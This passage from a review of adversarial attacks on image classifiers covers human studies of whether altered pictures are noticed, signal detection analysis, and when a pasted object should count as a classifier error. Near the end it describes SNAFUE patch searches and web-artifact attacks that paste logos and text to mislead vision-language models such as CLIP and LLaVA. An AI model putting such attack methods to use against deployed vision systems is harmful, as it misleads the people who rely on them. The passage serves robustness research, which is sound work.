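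Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered pictures were practically the same:

|μ_real − μ_altered| ≤ 0.2.

The margin of 0.2 is based on how much the average for real pictures varied across repeated draws of 50 participants from the first three experiments.

The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether an attack was imperceptible, because a study with too few people could miss a real difference. The test starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than the margin, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions.

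All six attacks failed. The last column gives the percentage of pictures on which each attack fooled the classifier.

| Attack | Method | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Redraws | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Redraws | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolours | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Redraws | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
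| cAdv | Recolours | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |

The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the most obvious to people. The classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary network would.

Real photographs received average ratings of only 0.59 to 1.03 out of 2, and the lowest average came from the experiment with the least obvious attack. People who find it hard to spot altered pictures seem to become suspicious of real ones too. A study therefore needs to include unaltered pictures in the same session, because the rating of an altered picture means little on its own.

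The automatic scores did poorly by comparison. Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings with 15 scores that, like MAD and LPIPS, measure an altered picture against its original. TOPIQ was the most consistent, but its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. NCF came first in a ranking that combined another set of eight measurements of image quality and variety, which also included TOPIQ.

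The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an older AI model that can interpret pictures, to rate each picture on the same scale. It rated 89–95 per cent of the altered pictures from four attacks negatively, but only 61 per cent of those from ACA and 29 per cent of those from AdvPP. This kind of check can catch obvious changes at little expense, but it was least reliable on the attacks that people also found hardest to spot.

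### How the question changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test with single pictures, half of them clean and half altered by M-Attack-V2. At a limit of 16 levels, participants identified 42 per cent of the altered pictures. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the other 58 per cent had passed human inspection. But participants wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the clean pictures, which suggests that they answered "altered" only when fairly sure.

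Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to see a difference from the willingness to report one. It measures ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of altered pictures that people flag, F is the share of clean pictures that they flag by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If people can't see any difference, H equals F and d′ is zero.

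The table applies this formula to the results. The second-to-last column estimates how often the same people would be right if they were equally willing to give either answer. The last column estimates how often they would be right if they had to pick the altered picture from a pair of unrelated pictures.

| Limit | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | d′ | Correct on single pictures | Correct on pairs |
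|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% | 90% |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% | 73% |

The estimates are approximate because they assume that viewers' suspicion follows normal distributions of equal width for clean and altered pictures, and because the shares are averages over groups of people. They still show how the same level of visibility can produce a detection rate of 42 per cent in one study and 90 per cent in another.

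Placing an altered picture beside its original should make the task even easier, because the viewer can compare matching details. But the answer options also matter, since Dutta and Zhang's participants could call both pictures clean instead of guessing.

The two studies with a limit of 8 levels also got very different results. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted more than 80 per cent of the altered pictures, while Zhao and colleagues' spotted 27.4 per cent. The studies used different attacks and photographs, and only Redgrave and Czajka showed people several versions of each picture. Neither figure is therefore a general measure of how visible a change of 8 levels is.

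Participants in all three studies knew that they were looking for altered pictures. Someone who sees a photograph without warning would probably miss more changes. Tong and colleagues point out that even a visible change need not arouse suspicion. For example, a person might see a lion's face on a water bottle and take it for a printed label. Asking people whether a picture has been altered could therefore give very different results from asking what they can see, even for the same patch.

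A short limit on viewing time could also make subtle attacks look more successful. Fazlija and colleagues set no limit, and sessions averaged 18 to 19 minutes for the first four attacks they tested but about 23 minutes for AdvPP and ACA, apparently because people looked longer when the changes were harder to find. They recommend excluding participants who average 2.5 seconds or less per picture.

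### A test for pasted patches

None of these studies showed people a pasted starting point or a refined version of one. Their results don't carry over directly to pasted images, because these patches combine a small area with a recognisable object.

A suitable test would vary the patch's width, its contrast with the original and its position. For example, widths of 25, 50 and 100 pixels, four levels of contrast, and placement on either a plain or a textured background would make 24 combinations. Each participant would see one altered picture for each combination and 24 clean ones, with no photograph appearing twice. One group would see single pictures, and another would see each picture beside its original.

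If answers are independent, the researcher would need about 140 people in each group to estimate a detection rate near 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points for every combination. But some people are more observant than others, and some photographs make changes easier to see, so the analysis should allow for both, as Fazlija and colleagues did.

Two kinds of control pictures would help explain the results. In one, the researcher would shuffle the pixel differences within the patch, which keeps its ℓ2 distance but removes the face. If people noticed the face more often than the shuffled version, that would mean its recognisable shape makes it more visible. In the other, the researcher would spread noise with the same ℓ2 distance over the whole picture, to measure how concentrating the change affects its visibility.

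The test should also include pictures from real attacks at several stages of refinement. A researcher who tested only transparent lion faces might miss visible blotches left by the Boundary Attack's random steps.

Participants should first describe a few pictures without any warning, which would show whether they mention the pasted object unprompted. The researcher should explain only after that that some pictures are altered, and ask participants to find them. Everyone should view the pictures on a computer screen at a fixed size, because a difference of 4 levels may be easier to see on some displays than on others.

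The results would give the contrast at which half of the participants notice the patch, for each width and background. A tester could then compare this threshold with the contrast that remains after 1,000 or 15,000 queries. To call a refined patch imperceptible, the tester would have to show that the rates at which people flag altered and clean pictures differ by less than a small margin set in advance.

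## Deciding whether a visible pasted object counts as an error

A classifier that returns "lion" for a water bottle with a lion's face on it has named something in the picture. Diehl and colleagues raised this objection to their own method. They wrote that their image of a Ford Model T with a pasted Tibetan mastiff should not count as adversarial, because it visibly contains both a car and a dog. Some pictures passed the success test without refinement, and they took this as a sign that the benchmark was reaching its limits.

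### When a label is wrong

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define a mistake by comparing the classifier with an "oracle", which in practice is a group of people. The oracle O gives each image its true label, or no label if people can't name what it shows. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any image made so that

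f(x_adv) ≠ O(x_adv).

Asking people about every image is expensive, so researchers usually set a distance limit and assume that no change within it alters the true label.

This oracle gives only one label per image, but a picture with a pasted object can have two acceptable labels. If L(x) is the set of labels that people accept for image x, the classifier makes a mistake when f(x_adv) is not in L(x_adv). The table applies this rule to three pictures that the classifier labels "lion".

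| What people see | Labels they accept | Is "lion" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| A water bottle and a lion's face | "water bottle", "lion" | No |
| A water bottle and a patch that nobody would call a lion | "water bottle" | Yes |
| Only a water bottle | "water bottle" | Yes |

Under this rule, "lion" is an error if people wouldn't call the patch a lion, whether or not they notice it. A tawny smear on the bottle may be obvious, but "lion" is still the wrong label for it. In most of the studies described earlier, viewers judged whether a picture had been altered, so the detection rates don't show what viewers would call the patch.

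ImageNet's labels don't define the classifier's task as naming the main object. If they did, answering "lion" could count as an error even when the pasted face is recognisable. The bottle may fill most of the picture while the face covers only a few per cent of it, and a person who had to choose one word might say "water bottle".

### How single-label scoring creates the problem

ImageNet stores one label per photograph, and top-1 accuracy, the usual score, counts any other answer as wrong. The same rule applies to attacks. The stored label remains "water bottle" after the attacker pastes in the lion, so "lion" counts as an error whatever the picture now shows.

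Several groups have relabelled all or part of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs to find out how many have more than one valid label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) used six models' predictions to propose labels and had five people judge each proposal. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) had three trained reviewers check every label that 72 models predicted. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators labelled the objects in each photograph and drew boxes around them.

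| Study | Photographs | Share with more than one valid label |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Those they relabelled, about half the set | About 29% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.2% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 | 33.3% |

The share depends on the method. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Volkov and colleagues put the share in that earlier study at 14.9 per cent of the whole set. Volkov and colleagues attribute their own higher figure to an early rule that annotators label every visible object, however small.

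Photographs with several valid labels rarely affect a targeted attack directly. In Shankar and colleagues' study, these photographs had 2.3 valid labels on average. A randomly chosen target class is already a valid label for the original photograph in only about one attack in 4,000. By contrast, pasting in a recognisable object creates a second valid label in every attack.

The relabelling studies matter more for what they show about the task that classifiers learn. One photograph shows a gown, a suit and a bow tie in the foreground, but its label is "picket fence", which is in the background. Volkov and colleagues explain that the label usually comes from the search query that found the photograph. They considered requiring the label to name the dominant object, but concluded that dominance is subjective and that many photographs have several equally prominent objects. A lion's face on a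 bottle could easily be as prominent as the bottle.

Classifiers learn which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to store. Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. Beyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among the valid labels would match the stored label "desktop computer" 29.9 per cent of the time, but two strong models matched it 71.1 per cent of the time. When a classifier outputs "lion" rather than "water bottle", it may be following a similar pattern in the labels.

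### Changes of true label within a distance limit

A stricter distance limit would exclude some visible patches, but distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, at 22. Both distances are below the 25.89 threshold for 299 × 299 images, and the first is also below the 19.4 threshold for 224 × 224 images. Random noise at the same distance was imperceptible.

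In these examples the new object replaces the old one, so the true label changes, for example from "goldfinch" to "pineapple". An ordinary attack benchmark would count a classifier that correctly returned "pineapple" as fooled, and one that wrongly returned "goldfinch" as robust.

Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. They altered digits to change what people read, showed the results to 40 people, and counted a change as successful if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new label. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.4, an automatic method succeeded on 37 per cent of digits and editing by hand on 88 per cent. They then tested a classifier mathematically proven to be at least 87 per cent accurate under any change within that limit. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of the 100 automatically altered digits, but its label matched people's for only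 63 per cent. For the 50 digits edited by hand, its label matched people's for 12 per cent.

Digits are much simpler than photographs, and the ImageNet evidence consists of examples, not a measured rate. But Tramèr and colleagues also prove more generally that constructing a perfect distance between images is at least as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect distance would always place images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, so anyone could use it to classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. A better image-quality score may reduce the number of disputed cases, but it would still be necessary to ask what the final picture shows.

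### Proposed remedies

Diehl and colleagues suggested that benchmarks use top-k classification or multi-object detection. Under top-5 scoring, an answer counts as correct if the stored label is among the classifier's five most likely labels. A classifier that ranks "lion" first and "water bottle" second would therefore be scored as correct on the picture with the pasted face.

Top-5 scoring would also excuse real errors. A refined picture lies just inside the "lion" region, and the class across the boundary is most likely "water bottle". That label would rank second, so the classifier would pass even if nobody could see a lion. Shankar and colleagues give another reason to think five guesses are too many. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a classifier can name them all for any picture of a turtle. Top-5 scoring also needs a list of labels, which label-only access doesn't provide.

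An object detector can report both the lion and the bottle. An attack would succeed only if the detector missed the bottle or reported a lion where people see none. This criterion gives the right result in all three cases, but it tests a detector instead of the original classifier. Detectors also have faults, as *The Elephant in the Room* showed with a pasted elephant.

Volkov and colleagues offer a way to keep a single-label test. They cut 38,628 crops from photographs, each as large as possible while containing exactly one annotated object. Starting from such a crop removes disputes about the original picture's label, but pasting in a lion makes the label ambiguous again.

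The most direct remedy for an existing classifier is to ask people to label the final picture. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a similar check, in which a panel of experts decides whether a model's new answer is valid. The wording of the question matters because, as Beyer and colleagues found, a label can seem plausible on its own but wrong beside the alternatives. In one case, a photograph labelled "quill" turned out to show a feather boa. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a procedure that avoids this problem by showing annotators several candidate labels and asking them to choose one for each distinct object.

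An attack test would need a modest number of human judgments. Five people judging 1,000 final pictures would give 5,000 sets of answers, compared with about 190,000 in Beyer and colleagues' project. People without special training often can't tell similar animals apart, so a tester could accept "snake" for a pasted garter snake, or ask an expert.

### When a visible patch exposes a real fault

If the patch doesn't resemble the predicted class, the objection about two objects no longer applies. Casper and colleagues built an automated search for such patches, called SNAFUE, to help people find weaknesses in a classifier. For each pair of an original class and a target class, it works as follows:

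1. Use an image generator to make synthetic patches that push pictures of the original class towards the target label. A second classifier steers the patches away from looking like the target class.
2. Run these patches and about 265,000 natural images through the network under test, and record the activity in its second-to-last layer.
3. Select the 300 natural images whose activity is most similar to that of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels.
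4. Paste them at random positions into 50 pictures of the original class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class the most.

The first two steps require full access to the network, but a tester who sees only another classifier's output labels can still try the resulting patches on it.

Casper and colleagues first reproduced all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of from earlier work. They then paired each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 SNAFUE patches they kept, 6.9 per cent had a success rate of at least half, after subtracting the percentage of unaltered pictures that already got the target label. That share is about two-thirds of the share for patches cut from real photographs of the target class, even though SNAFUE's patches should not show that class. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs,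 at least one patch worked on at least one picture.

Many of the successful patches fit patterns that a person could describe. Patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label bicycles built for two as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the dataset. They think others come from how the network represents images, such as treating black-and-white birds like killer whales, or red and orange cars like fiddler crabs.

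People also need to check some of these results. The search uses the network's own labels to exclude patches that show the target class, but this filter missed photographs of African elephants when the target was "Indian elephant". A patch may also work partly by covering the original object, especially when the two classes are already easy to confuse.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on vision-language models, including CLIP and LLaVA. They collected logos and text from a large set of web images and discarded any text that exactly matched a class name. They pasted each item at random positions into pictures that did not show the target class, ranked the items by how often the model returned that class, and searched for the best position. Combining several items brought the success rate close to 100 per cent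 in some tests. Items found on one model kept up to 90 per cent of their effectiveness on another. Describing the pasted items in the model's prompt lowered success rates by at most 15 per cent.

Whether a visible pasted object has caused an error depends on what the model was supposed to answer. One task in the logo experiments was to judge a person's age. A retirement logo in the corner doesn't make a young person old, so "senior" is wrong even though everybody can see the logo. Brown logos pushed models towards "brown hair", which is also plainly a mistake about the person. But a logo containing the word "Japan" could be reasonable evidence if the question is where a photograph was taken.

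### Three worked verdicts

Suppose a tester shows each final picture to 40 people, who tick every label that applies from a list of eight. The tester accepts a label if at least 70 per cent of them tick it, as in the study of digits, and rejects it if 10 per cent or fewer do. Labels in between are undecided. The three results below are imaginary.

A classifier returns "lion" for a photograph of a water bottle with a recognisable lion's face pasted on it, at an ℓ2 distance of 24. Of the 40 people who label the picture, 38 tick "lion" and 37 tick "water bottle". The picture is within the usual distance threshold, but the classifier has made no mistake, so the tester should not count it as a successful attack. The picture can still be used as a starting point for refinement.

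The tester pastes a black-and-white bird into a photograph of a grey whale, at a distance of 40, and the classifier returns "killer whale". Nearly everyone ticks "grey whale" and the name of the bird, and only one person ticks "killer whale". The classifier's answer is an error, even though the patch is obvious and the distance is far above the threshold. To find out whether the bird causes the error, the tester pastes it into 50 other photographs of grey whales, then repeats the test with a plain grey patch of the same size. If the bird produces "killer whale" 30 times and the grey patch only twice, the classifier probably associates the bird's appearance with killer whales.

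After 900 queries, the picture of the bottle is at a distance of 1.5 from the original, and the classifier still returns "lion". All 40 people tick "water bottle" and none ticks "lion". Another group compares the picture with the original and notices no difference. This is a real error and an adversarial example in the usual sense, provided that the classifier still returns "lion" after the tester saves and reloads the file. If 15 of the 40 had ticked "lion", the case would be undecided, and the tester would need to fade the lion's face further before counting the attack as a success.
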